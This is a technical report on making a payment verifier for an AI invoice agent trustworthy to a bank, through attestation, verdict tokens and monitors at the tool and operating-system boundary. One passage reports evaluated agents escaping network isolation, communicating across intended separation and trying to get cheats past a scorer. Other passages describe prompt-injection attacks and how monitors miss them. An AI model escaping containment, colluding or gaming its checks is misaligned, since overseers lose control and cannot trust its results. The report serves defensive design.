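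The agent normally has no permission to write to the verifier's part of the cache, but this separation depends on the server's bookkeeping, and the agent constantly sends that server new input. The bank would have to count the whole server as part of the verifier's trusted computing base, and the audit firm would have to read its code. Omega would not solve this problem, because its model service runs at level 2 beside the agents. The platform separates the service from the agents through the page tables it assigns, so the service lacks the policy engine's stronger protection.

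#### Splitting one GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU technology (MIG) could let the verifier and the agent run on separate instances of the same GPU. According to *Flex-MIG* (2025), it divides one A100 GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own computing units, cache and memory. An alternative called MPS also lets programs run side by side, but they share cache and memory. However, *PAGE404* (2026) reports an attack between MIG instances whose containers share a driver.

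It is doubtful whether partitioning works with confidential mode. An NVIDIA product page advertises Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with up to seven instances, each isolated by confidential computing. But in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user who tried the combination got an error message, and the reply was "MIG + CC is not currently supported". In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that the first white paper included several customers sharing one GPU as a use case, but the newer one did not. The person who replied thought the hardware might support it but had not tried it.

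The technical documents support the sceptics. NVIDIA's newer white paper lists modes in which a virtual machine receives one or more whole GPUs, and its release notes describe one whole B200 for each confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* has stricter rules for confidential containers, under which the operator must switch every GPU on a host to confidential mode and assign them all to a single virtual machine. Under those rules, an agent and a verifier that each need a confidential GPU in a separate virtual machine would need two hosts. They also could not agree to share GPU data, because programs cannot pass references to GPU memory beyond the trusted boundary, according to an NVIDIA operations guide.

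An operator who wants both confidential computing and a separate language-model verifier should plan for a whole extra GPU, and possibly an extra server. Without the extra GPU, the verifier can run a small model on the CPU or share an inference server with the agent.

### Separation kernels and proved isolation

Confidence in the barriers described so far rests on the manufacturer's claims and on testing. For much smaller systems, researchers have proved isolation mathematically. A separation kernel is a minimal operating-system core that divides a machine into partitions and lets information pass between them only along channels that a policy permits. The best-known proofs concern seL4, a small kernel that developers can configure as a separation kernel.

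The property they prove is a form of noninterference. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes the version for seL4, which says how one step of the system may affect a partition $p$. Write $s \sim_p t$ if $p$ cannot tell the machine states $s$ and $t$ apart. Let $c$ be the partition that is running, let $S$ stand for the scheduler, and let $c \leadsto p$ mean that the policy allows $c$ to send information to $p$. If $s'$ and $t'$ are the states after the step, then

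$$s \sim_S t \,\wedge\, s \sim_p t \,\wedge\, (c \leadsto p \Rightarrow s \sim_c t) \;\Longrightarrow\; s' \sim_p t'$$

For the payment system, the policy would let the agent send data to the verifier, and the verifier send data to the program that contacts the bank, but would give the agent no direct channel to that program. If two states differ only in the agent's private memory, then after the agent runs for a step, what the program can observe is the same in both, so nothing has reached it directly from the agent. Information may still travel from the agent to the bank, but only through the verifier. *Formalization of security* (2026), an overview of machine-checked proofs, calls this kind of policy intransitive.

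The proof for seL4 took 27,756 lines and about 51 person-months, and it built on an earlier proof that the kernel's C code follows its specification. It also requires an inflexible configuration in which every partition gets fixed time slices and the kernel never delivers interrupts to partitions at unpredictable moments. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) explains that the guarantee covers information that passes through machine state visible to the kernel, but not leaks through timing. By 2023, the seL4 proofs covered 64-bit RISC-V processors as well as 32-bit Arm, whereas the confidential GPUs discussed above work with Intel and AMD servers. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015) describes another kernel with proved isolation, for ARMv7 processors, as a "tiny proof-of-concept".

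A rule-based payment verifier could run in a partition of such a kernel beside the software that controls the agent, and the bank would have better reasons to believe the two are separate than Omega's Linux layer can give. The bank would still need attestation to know that the company had started the proved kernel in the required configuration. A proof about the kernel's state does not cover a language model on a GPU, because the GPU has its own memory and firmware and a separate processor that receives commands.

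For the payment company, running the verifier in a separate confidential virtual machine seems the most sensible choice. The verifier could use either rules or a small language model that runs on the processor. With this setup, the bank doesn't have to check the agent's software, and the main measured overheads hardly affect a single verifier that runs all week. The table compares this choice with the others.

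| Placement | What enforces the boundary | What the evidence covers | What agent and verifier still share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enclave for both | Ordinary software inside the enclave | The wrapper and its guardrail, but not the agent | Kernel, memory and network proxies | Responses 25–38% slower; a server at 18.5 times the hourly price of a small one |
| Privilege levels in one confidential virtual machine | The processor's memory permissions for each level | Platform, policy, agent, model, input and result | Processor and platform software; also the GPU if the verifier uses a model | 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, in a prototype without the levels |
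| Separate confidential virtual machines | The processor's memory protection for each machine | Each machine's image, but not secrets that arrive later | Processor, firmware and hypervisor | About 18 seconds to boot; about 500 machines per host; an extra GPU if both need a confidential one |
| Separate server, with a security chip for evidence | Physical separation and the network interface | The verifier's boot sequence and configuration | The network, and often the administrators | A second server and a network trip for each check |

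## Tying the evidence to one verifier, one agent and one action

With the payment verifier in its own confidential virtual machine, the company could put the agent in an attested machine too and send the bank a report for each. Both reports could be genuine, with measurements that match their reference values, and the bank still wouldn't know whether the two machines had ever exchanged a message. The agent might send its transfers to a second, doctored verifier, while the approved one checks no transfers and only answers the bank's challenges. Even if the approved verifier did examine something this morning, neither report connects its verdict to the transfer of 48,200 euros.

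The two reports form composite evidence, which an appraiser can judge as a whole, only if at least one of them is tied to the other. A simple way to tie them is to have the verifier require a report from the agent's machine before it accepts any request. The verifier checks that report and includes the agent's measurement in every verdict it signs. The bank then checks the verifier's machine directly and learns about the agent's machine through it, provided the audit firm has read the verifier's code for checking the agent's report.

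### Genuine evidence from a different machine

A fresh nonce shows that a report is recent, but not which machine produced it. Suppose the company runs a doctored verifier on machine D and the approved one on machine G. The bank connects to D and sends a nonce. D forwards the nonce to G and returns G's genuine report to the bank, with the correct signature, measurement and nonce.

Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, called this a cuckoo attack. In the case he studied, a person tries to find out whether their own computer is clean, but malware on it can relay every question to a security chip somewhere else. His formal model suggested several remedies, but he found no fully satisfying way to implement any of them. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client applications, still has to defend against a compromised application that relays the attestation request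 to a machine with the expected software.

*simTPM* (2019) gives the two preferred remedies for security chips. One is a hard-wired connection to the chip on the board, which a bank in another city can't use. The other is to know the public key of the intended machine's chip in advance. *SGXIO* (2017) relies on the second remedy for an enclave that checks the hypervisor beneath it. If the enclave can't tell which chip produced a report, an attacker can send it a valid report from another computer, and it will approve a compromised hypervisor. The bank could likewise keep a list of keys for the company's machines, but somebody would have to confirm each key and update the list whenever the cloud provider moved the verifier to a new host.

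The bank needs to know that the attested software is the party at the other end of the connection, but for most purposes it doesn't need to know which physical machine it has reached.

### Putting the connection into the report

Attested TLS combines remote attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. The basic version works like the bank's check on Monday morning. The report contains the hash of a fresh public key, and the bank continues only if the other side proves that it holds the matching private key. Machine D can still fetch a report from G, but that report contains the hash of G's public key, and D cannot use G's private key.

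This is an improvement, but recent analyses have found two kinds of attack on protocols that use it. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol, both of which send attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. The client can check what software answered but can no longer check whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server. According to the draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs a machine's attestation key, but the key can come from any machine in the world. Ordinary TLS has the opposite gap, because it establishes trust in the server's network name but gives no assurance about the software (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, 2026). The bank should therefore check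 both the company's certificate and the report.

The other kind of attack is a relay that works despite the binding. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, an automated prover, to model protocols that attest during the TLS handshake, when the two sides agree on keys. They tested seven values that designers put in the attestation report: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived early from the handshake keys, the server's public key, and three combinations. They report that all seven are insecure.

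A nonce alone fails because D can forward it. The attack on the server's public key also assumes that the attacker has obtained the private key. With that key, D can complete its own handshake with the bank and present G's report as its own. Sardar and colleagues argue that this can happen without physical access, because ordinary software inside the virtual machine generates the key, and the hardware signs whatever user data it receives without checking how the key was generated. They point to a documented fault in which AMD's Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success.

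*TEE Anchor* (2026), by contrast, rates as robust the designs that bind the server's certificate, and rates as weak only those that bind a nonce alone, because under its assumptions the private key leaks only through a physical attack. The two works agree about what an attacker with the key could do but disagree about how likely an attacker is to get it.

Several vendors have sided with Sardar and colleagues, at least in practice. The flaw received a public identifier, CVE-2026-33697, in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The draft IETF protocol was withdrawn in July, and the vendor Privasys moved two of its libraries to a different design in September. The people who found the flaw wrote the draft that reports these events, and they promote an alternative, but the security conference ESORICS 2026 has accepted the underlying paper. One of the seven is the combination of an attestation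 nonce and the server's public key, which closely resembles what the bank checked on Monday morning.

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026), presented to an IETF audience in March, proposes attesting after the handshake instead. By then both sides share secret keys unique to that connection, and the report can include a value derived from them. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different keys. G's report matches the connection between D and G, so the bank, which is on the other connection, rejects it even if the server's private key has leaked.

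Another proposal stays within the handshake. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which uses the one-time value $Y = g^y$ that the server sends when the two sides agree on keys. The report contains

$$b = H(\text{Encode}(\text{server-role tag}, \text{group}, Y))$$

and the client computes the same hash from the $Y$ it received. The secret $y$ should serve a single connection, so a leak would expose less than the loss of a long-lived key. But $Y$ is public, and Sardar and colleagues maintain that only a shared secret stops relays. TLSLatch is not among the seven mechanisms they modelled, so the disagreement is open. The IETF working group on attested TLS may settle it, since according to Sardar's slides from April 2026 it is the first in the organisation's history with formal analysis in its charter.

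The bank can depend less on the outcome by having the verifier sign each verdict with the key whose hash is in the report. A machine in the middle can then read or withhold verdicts, but it can't change or forge them. The private signing key still has to stay inside the verifier.

### A verdict token for one payment

The signature has to cover everything that makes this payment different from others. Before the agent's transfer goes to the verifier, the bank issues a random nonce. The verifier examines the transfer and, if it approves, computes

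$$h = H(a, x, r, p, c, n, e)$$

and sends the seven fields together with $\text{Sign}_{sk}(h)$, where $sk$ is the private key that matches the attested $pk$. Here $a$ is the action, "single transfer", and $x$ holds its arguments, which are the amount, the currency and the invoice number. The recipient $r$ is the supplier's account, and $p$ is the version of the policy that the verifier applied. The context digest $c$ is a hash of what the verifier looked at, such as the invoice, the purchase order and the agent's attestation report. The last two fields are the bank's nonce $n$ and the expiry time $e$.

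The bank checks the signature against $pk$ and compares the fields with the transfer it is about to execute. Each field blocks a particular abuse that would be possible if the verifier left that field out.

| Field left out | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Action | The agent uses the approval of a single transfer to set up a monthly standing order for the same amount and account. |
| Arguments | The amount changes from 48,200 to 482,000 euros after approval. |
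| Recipient | The approved sum goes to an account that the verifier never saw. |
| Policy version | The company gets its approval from a verifier that still applies last year's rules, and the bank cannot tell. |
| Context digest | The company shows the verifier one purchase order and the auditors another, and nobody can prove which one the verifier approved. |
| Nonce | The agent submits the same token twice before it expires, and the supplier receives 96,400 euros. |
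| Expiry | Somebody keeps an unused token for months and submits it after the company has cancelled the order. |

The bank's nonce also prevents the company from using the token at a second bank, which would not recognise a nonce it never issued.

The context digest differs from the other fields because the bank usually doesn't have the purchase order it would need to recompute the hash. The digest is mainly useful in a later dispute. It can also reveal more than the company intends. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, point out that a public hash lets anyone with a short list of candidate texts find the correct one. If only three suppliers could have sent the invoice, a competitor might try all three. Adding a private random value to the text before hashing it would prevent this.

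Several requirements in Wang and Tian's analysis of signed records for model requests also apply to payments. The person or program that checks a record must compute the expected hashes from its own copy of the request, not from objects that arrive with the record. Otherwise an attacker can send a false record with objects that match it. Both sides must also encode the fields in exactly one way. If the verifier joined the digits, an amount of 48200 followed by invoice number 17 would give the same string as an amount of 4820017 with no invoice number.

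Single use needs care as well. The bank has to check that a nonce is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step, or two copies that arrive at the same moment may both pass. Random nonces must be long enough not to repeat. For $\nu$ nonces of $b$ bits, Wang and Tian bound the probability of any repetition by

$$\frac{\nu(\nu-1)}{2^{b+1}}$$

Over a million payments, the chance that any random 128-bit nonce repeats is about $1.5 \times 10^{-27}$. With 32-bit nonces, the bank should expect more than a hundred repeats.

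A policy that changes often can stay outside the measured image. In Wang and Tian's design, the operator and the client each supply a policy, and the attested program permits only what both allow. If the company permitted transfers up to 60,000 euros and the bank up to 50,000, a payment verifier built this way would apply the lower limit. The token would then need to identify both policies.

The verifier could also request a new hardware report for each payment, with the hash $h$ in the user data field. That avoids a separate signing key but is slower. Jin and colleagues needed about 98 milliseconds to produce a report, whereas nearly all signatures in Wang and Tian's tests took at most 0.107 milliseconds. The figures come from different machines, and Wang and Tian measured theirs outside an enclave, but the gap is large enough to favour attesting the key once and signing many times.

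### When the verifier asks a model somewhere else

So far the verifier has made its decision inside the attested machine. If it asks a language model at an outside provider instead, as Proof-of-Guardrail did, the measurement does not cover that model. The verdict token would still have a valid signature, but the bank could not tell which model made the decision.

Such calls often pass through a router, a service that forwards requests to several model providers. The router decrypts every request and opens a new connection to the provider, so its operator can read and change everything that passes through. Wang and Tian cite a study of 428 routers that found malicious code in returned tool calls, access to planted credentials, and one transfer out of a wallet the researchers had set up.

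AEGIS, a relay built by Xie and colleagues, rules out the router operator as one of these suspects. A small program on the client's side checks the enclave's report before it sends anything. The enclave then forwards the request and the answer without changing a byte. The operator still chooses the account and the provider, but must pick the provider by name from a list in the measured image and cannot supply an address. With three valid choices, the operator has $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of influence over where each request goes.

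Xie and colleagues tried four attacks: rewriting a tool call, replacing a software package with a similarly named malicious one, making that replacement only when a chosen trigger occurred, and searching the traffic for passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router, but none worked on AEGIS. For small requests, the relay added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same program outside an enclave. Large requests were delayed more, by up to 183 milliseconds for 4 megabytes, which a company that submits scanned invoices might notice. The attestation report contains a nonce and the hash of the enclave's certificate, so AEGIS also depends on the certificate's private key staying secret.

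Wang and Tian instead address which route a request took. The client sets a contract that specifies where a request may start, which fallbacks are acceptable after which failures, and how many attempts are allowed. A company might require its best fraud-detection model and accept a cheaper one only after a timeout. Going straight to the cheaper model would break the contract, even though the contract allows that model as a fallback. When the answer is complete, the attested program signs a record of the attempts, the charge and a hash of the response. In one test, the researchers deleted the failed first attempt from the record, and the client's check rejected the altered record.

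This protection added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile for requests sent one at a time, and peak throughput was 79% of an unprotected gateway's. Those measurements come from a single Apple computer without an enclave. A prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves completed 30 live requests, each with only one permitted route, so nobody has yet tested the fallback rules with live providers.

Neither design identifies the model that answered. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest. Wang and Tian state that they infer nothing about the provider's internal model from the name in the request, and they cite audits that found services selling one model under another's name. With either system, the bank could learn that the verifier's exact question went to a particular company's server and that the exact answer came back. To learn more, it would need attestation from the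 provider's own machines. AEGIS could in principle require this of the next server in the chain, but its prototype does not. The payment company can avoid the problem by running a small model inside the verifier's own machine.

### Formats for evidence, and a missing check

The Entity Attestation Token, which the IETF specified in RFC 9711 in 2025, is a common format for signed claims. If every verifier used its own format instead, a bank with hundreds of corporate customers would need hundreds of parsers. A token can contain other tokens as submodules, so one token could hold claims about the verifier's machine, its GPU and the agent's machine. The IETF draft AR4SI defines four levels of trust for the appraiser's answer (none, affirming, warning and contraindicated), and a second draft, EAR, puts them into a signed token.

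These formats describe machines, whereas an action evidence package records an agent's action, who authorised it, the inputs and the outcome in a signed, append-only record. On its own, the package contains only what the agent reports about itself. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* therefore pairs it with a hardware report and gives separate verdicts on whether somebody authorised the action and whether the platform matched its reference values. The combination of "authorised" and "contested" deserves particular attention, because it means that somebody authorised the action but the machine was not the one the operator described.

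In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) sent such a package through Project Veraison's appraisal software. He recorded the hash of the action's outcome in a register of a software-emulated TPM and had the TPM sign the register's value. Veraison returned "affirming" for the correct outcome and "contraindicated" when he substituted another outcome or changed one byte of the signed data. But the appraiser had to know the expected register value beforehand, and a payment verifier would produce a different value for every transfer. Putting the outcome's hash next to the nonce in the signed data would suit payments better. Sokolov mentions this option but did not test it in this paper.

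The test also revealed a flaw in Veraison, which still returned "affirming" when Sokolov resubmitted an old report in a new session. Veraison's framework issues a nonce for each session, which is meant to prevent such replays. But the module for this kind of TPM evidence never compared that nonce with the one in the signed report, so an operator could pass off an old report as new. The framework also copies the session's nonce into the result, which makes it look as if freshness was checked.

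Sokolov then read the code of Veraison's other modules. Both TPM modules lacked the comparison, but the three he examined for other hardware, including AMD SEV-SNP, performed it. A bank that uses Veraison to check an AMD confidential virtual machine would not have this problem, but one that relies on a security chip in a separate server might. His repair adds one line of code that passes the signed nonce on and a rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison rated the same old report "contraindicated". He reported the flaw in June 2026, and in July a Veraison maintainer approved a change that passes the nonce on and adds tests for replay. That change does not include his comparison rule, so operators may have to add one themselves.

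The documents defining these formats have very different standing. Anyone can publish an individual draft through the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. TRACE, another format in this area, was contributed to the Linux Foundation in August 2026, which gives it a host organisation but does not make it an IETF standard.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 | Roles in remote attestation | Published, informational |
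| RFC 9711 | Entity Attestation Token | Proposed Standard, 2025 |
| RFC 9999 | A wrapper that groups several pieces of evidence | Published RFC |
| AR4SI, EAR | Levels of trust and the appraiser's signed result | Working-group drafts |
| CoRIM | Format for reference values | Working-group draft |
| Action evidence packages with hardware evidence | Linking an agent's record to a platform report | Individual draft, not adopted |
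| *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* | Relay attacks on attested TLS | Individual draft |
| TRACE | Evidence format | Linux Foundation contribution |

### Who checks the appraiser

In the Veraison case, the attested machine worked correctly and the appraiser was at fault. A bank that used the service would have received a properly signed "affirming" result for an outdated report. The appraiser can attest its own software to the bank, but then a program at the bank has to check that report, and that program could also be faulty.

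Appraisers are also hard to inspect. Trustee, an open-source appraiser for confidential containers, includes 11 modules for different platforms. They run in one process and link large libraries in which attackers have found serious flaws, and a bug in one module can corrupt the results for all platforms. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) moves this code out of the appraiser. The attested machine sends its evidence with the program that checks it, or a reference to that program. The program is a WebAssembly component, which is portable and runs in a sandbox. The appraiser hashes the component and runs it with a limited computing budget and no network access unless it trusts the signer. It then puts the component's hash and the signer's public key in the signed result.

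The bank can accept the checking program from the company under examination because the bank decides which components count. If the company sends a component that approves everything, the component's hash won't be on the bank's list. The appraiser must also choose the reference values based on the component's identity, never its output, because a malicious component's output could name any processor as the source of its evidence. In tests on AMD evidence, the added delay stayed below 3 milliseconds with accelerated cryptography.

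The same method can handle composite evidence. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues wrote a component that checks a virtual machine's hardware report, confirms that the report contains the hash of the machine's container policy, and then lists the programs the policy allows. An appraiser could not determine what the policy permits from the hash alone.

TrustMee cannot detect mistakes in an approved component. If a component left out the nonce comparison, as Veraison's TPM modules did, TrustMee would still run it and sign the result. But the bank would know which component had produced each past result, and could remove that component's hash from its list once somebody found the error.

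Xie and colleagues show how the regress might end in a short public program, a relay called AEGIS. Anyone can rebuild the relay and compare its measurement. The operator also records each release in a public append-only log, which prevents the operator from quietly giving one client a different version. By a broad count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open gateway.

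Even so, an audit of short code can miss flaws. In the pilot, a coding agent missed two planted flaws. One was a mismatch in the destination address, and the other let the host control which model the request named. In a payment verifier, either could send the invoice to the wrong model. The short program also depends on a much larger compiler, enclave toolkit and base image, although their many users can share the work of checking them. Xie and colleagues argue that some trusted code is unavoidable, since no automatic method can decide what an arbitrary program will do.

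The bank's final check can be a shorter program than any of these systems. It must verify two signatures and a chain of certificates, compare a measurement, two nonces and the hash of a key, and match the token's fields to the transfer. The bank can run the program on its own computers, which it already trusts with its customers' accounts, so attesting the program to anyone else would add little. Every report the program accepts depends on the manufacturer's root key, and the bank cannot determine whether that key is safe by reading the code.

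## Making every action pass through the verifier

Suppose the bank has completed every check described so far. It has good evidence that the approved verifier is running and that the private key behind $pk$ has stayed inside it. The company could still pay someone without going through the verifier. An accountant may have a password for the bank's website, an old script may contain a working payment credential, and another server may run an undisclosed second agent. None of this would change the verifier's attestation report, which covers only the machine the verifier runs on.

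The missing property is complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. It concerns the whole deployment, including every network connection, every credential and every computer that could use them. Even if the company attested a hundred machines, the bank would not know whether another machine could act without going through the verifier.

Operators can be wrong about their own systems too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the cybersecurity evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and investigated the incident, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them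 apart. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents spent days trying to get cheats accepted by the evaluation's scorer, which did the job of a verifier. OpenAI missed the routes around its controls even though it owned the machines and designed the isolation, so a bank examining a customer's network from outside would probably do no better.

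### A proxy at the tool interface

Agents mostly act through tools, so an obvious place for the verifier is between the agent and its tools. A proxy there receives each proposed call, such as a transfer with its amount and account number, and forwards it only after the verifier approves it. The verifier gets a clear description of the action and doesn't have to reconstruct it from network traffic.

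*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which works this way. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which. Its rules can follow these links over any number of steps. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data could have influenced it. In five attack trials, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data leaked it every time, while agents under FORGE never did. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, adding FORGE to a defence that repeats the user's request reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, the median check took less than a millisecond.

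FORGE's guarantee depends on complete mediation, which means developers must have placed a check at every point where a relevant action can leave the agent's software. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) make a similar assumption for their tool monitor in *Agenra*. They proved much of the monitor's core correct, but only a Python interface separates it from the agent, and that interface does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If the invoice agent can write and run a script, the script can contact the bank directly without going through the proxy. A proxy is therefore enough only if the agent has no way to act except through declared tools, which is why Omega gives its agents no direct input or output.

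### Monitors at the operating-system boundary

A monitor beneath the agent can also catch actions that no tool declared. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can reach the outside only through a shared working directory, a network proxy and a terminal. Tool calls and scripts the agent writes both reach this boundary as file operations or network requests, so the monitor treats them alike. The agent needs no changes.

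Many actions look harmless until a later step shows their purpose. Hempel and colleagues give the example of a setup guide that tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. This hook tries to send away a private key, but refusing all hooks would break legitimate work because they are common. Kairos can release, refuse or hold an action. It holds the hook by writing it to a copy of the directory that only the agent can see, and the agent carries on. When the hook runs and tries to send the key, Kairos refuses the request and discards the hook. It can also hold a network request at the proxy and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, Kairos has to decide before the request goes out.

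A fixed policy makes most of the decisions. It blocks any action the operator has explicitly forbidden. It releases an action if the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient or the command, came from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. Everything else goes to a person or to a second language model, which can release a held action but not a blocked one. For the invoice agent, an account number from the supplier list would pass, while one that appears only in an invoice would go to the person or second model. The policy identifies trusted values by comparing text, ignoring capitals and spaces, so it would probably miss a hidden instruction to pay the wrong supplier if that supplier is on the list.

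On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. When Hempel and colleagues refused every action that the policy did not release, attacks were about as rare, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The policy therefore provided nearly all the security, and holding doubtful actions rather than refusing them kept the agent useful. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request.

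Attackers who rewrote their instructions over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases with the defence, compared with 52.4% without it. The remaining successes involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to act on a document, such as paying an invoice, and the second model mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

These attack figures do not come from tests of the boundary itself. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each simulated call into an event for the monitor. The adapter also supplied tool names and arguments, which would not be available at the real boundary. The claim that nothing escapes depends on the design and on the assumptions that the three channels are the only ones and that the host is trustworthy. Traffic to the agent's model provider passes without a decision, and credentials stored in the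 virtual machine's own file system are outside the monitor's control.

#### Why a shell command is hard to judge in advance

A text command can start a program that reads further instructions from a file, and the command's effect can depend on anything the agent did earlier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three commands. An agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. Because the two upload commands are identical, a filter that reads commands one at a time must allow both or refuse both, even though only the second leaks anything.

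Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, where changes do not yet affect the real files. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system), and a proxy holds any outgoing network traffic. Tether then translates the record into a short sequence of abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

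Every file $f$ has a label $\sigma(f)$, such as Public or Sensitive, and a copy takes on the label of its source. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the label of everything the agent has read into its own context. To upload $f$ to a site that is not on an approved list, the policy requires

$$\mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(f) \sqsubseteq \text{Public}$$

where $\sqcup$ selects the more restrictive label and $\sqsubseteq$ means "no more restrictive than". After the agent copies the inventory, $\sigma(\text{report})$ is Sensitive and the repeated upload fails. The same rule works if the agent passes the data through ten temporary files first.

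System calls don't show what a program did with the data it read, so if a program reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second file as possibly containing data from the first. This reduces the risk of missed leaks but causes false alarms. For instance, a text search through a whole disk counts as reading every secret file on it.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system-administration work. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. They also tested the automatic reviewer of Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, which uses a language model to judge commands. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy in its instructions, the reviewer stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

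The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action. The researchers left out runs with background processes or database queries, which the current system can block but not follow in detail. This would matter in an accounts department, which relies heavily on databases. They also left out attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. Among the runs left out of the main test, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content. The policy may also do worse on new tasks, because the researchers refined it using runs from the benchmarks.

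Sistla and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove properties of their policy, such as that secret data never goes to an outside host. The proofs start from abstract actions, so they depend on Tether correctly translating system calls into those actions. An attacking agent exposed gaps in that translation, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the system.

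Both monitors protect the company from its agent much better than a proxy can. They protect the bank less, because the company controls the host they run on. Even if the company attested that host to prove that a monitor is present, it could still run another agent elsewhere.

### Giving the verifier the only key

The bank can move the decisive check to its own payment system, because it can list the ways into that system but not every route out of the company. Only the verifier holds the payment credential, hardware makes that credential available only to software with the approved measurement, and the bank rejects every transfer without the verifier's signature. The agent can then open any connection, but a transfer it sends straight to the bank fails because it has no valid verdict token.

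For any transfer $t$ from the company's account, the bank can now reason as follows:

$$\text{Executed}(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Signed}_{sk}(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Approved}(t)$$

The first implication depends on the bank's own software requiring a fresh token that matches the transfer. The second requires that only the verifier can use $sk$ and that its code signs only what the verifier has approved. The attestation report gives the bank evidence about the key, and the audit firm's review gives it evidence about the code. Neither implication involves the company's network, so the bank no longer needs to know how many agents the company runs or what they can connect to.

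For every way of moving money from the account, including the website, telephone and direct debit, the bank must either require a token or close the channel. This is inconvenient, since even the finance director could not make an urgent payment by hand without a verdict. The guarantee also does not cover accounts that the company holds at other banks.

#### Releasing a key only to approved software

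The simplest credential is a key pair that the verifier generates at startup. Nobody else has ever held the private key, and a service such as a bank only has to register the public one. But the verifier loses the key when it restarts, and some services require customers to use a credential that the service issues. A separate service, called a key broker, can store such a credential and release it to the verifier after attestation.

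The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes this procedure for the keys that decrypt confidential model weights. The procedure would work the same way for a payment credential.

The broker checks the machine much as the bank checks the verifier, with a fresh challenge and a temporary public key tied to the evidence. If the measurement is on the broker's list of accepted values, the broker encrypts the credential with that key, so a machine that relayed another machine's evidence cannot decrypt it.

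The permission expires unless the machine renews it. Once it expires, the software must stop and delete its copy. In the foundation's demonstration, the broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused to release it for a changed one. The demonstration used synthetic evidence and no enclave, so it tested only the decision logic.

If the company's administrators run the broker, they can copy the credential before any verifier receives it. To prevent this, the bank could run the broker itself or require the company to run it on an attested machine.

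### Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a way to hold agents' keys for the services they commonly use, such as code hosts and cloud platforms. The design is based on the passkey, a key that a person's device stores for one website and uses only after a gesture such as a fingerprint scan. An agent cannot make such a gesture, so a separate program, the authenticator, holds its keys and decides when to sign. The authenticator keeps a different key for each pair of agent and service.

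A person first signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the permitted actions, an expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval. For each action that needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone, and the approval covers only that action. The software that launched the agent takes the web address for each signature from the live connection. The agent's model cannot choose the address, so a hijacked agent cannot get a signature for one site and use it at another.

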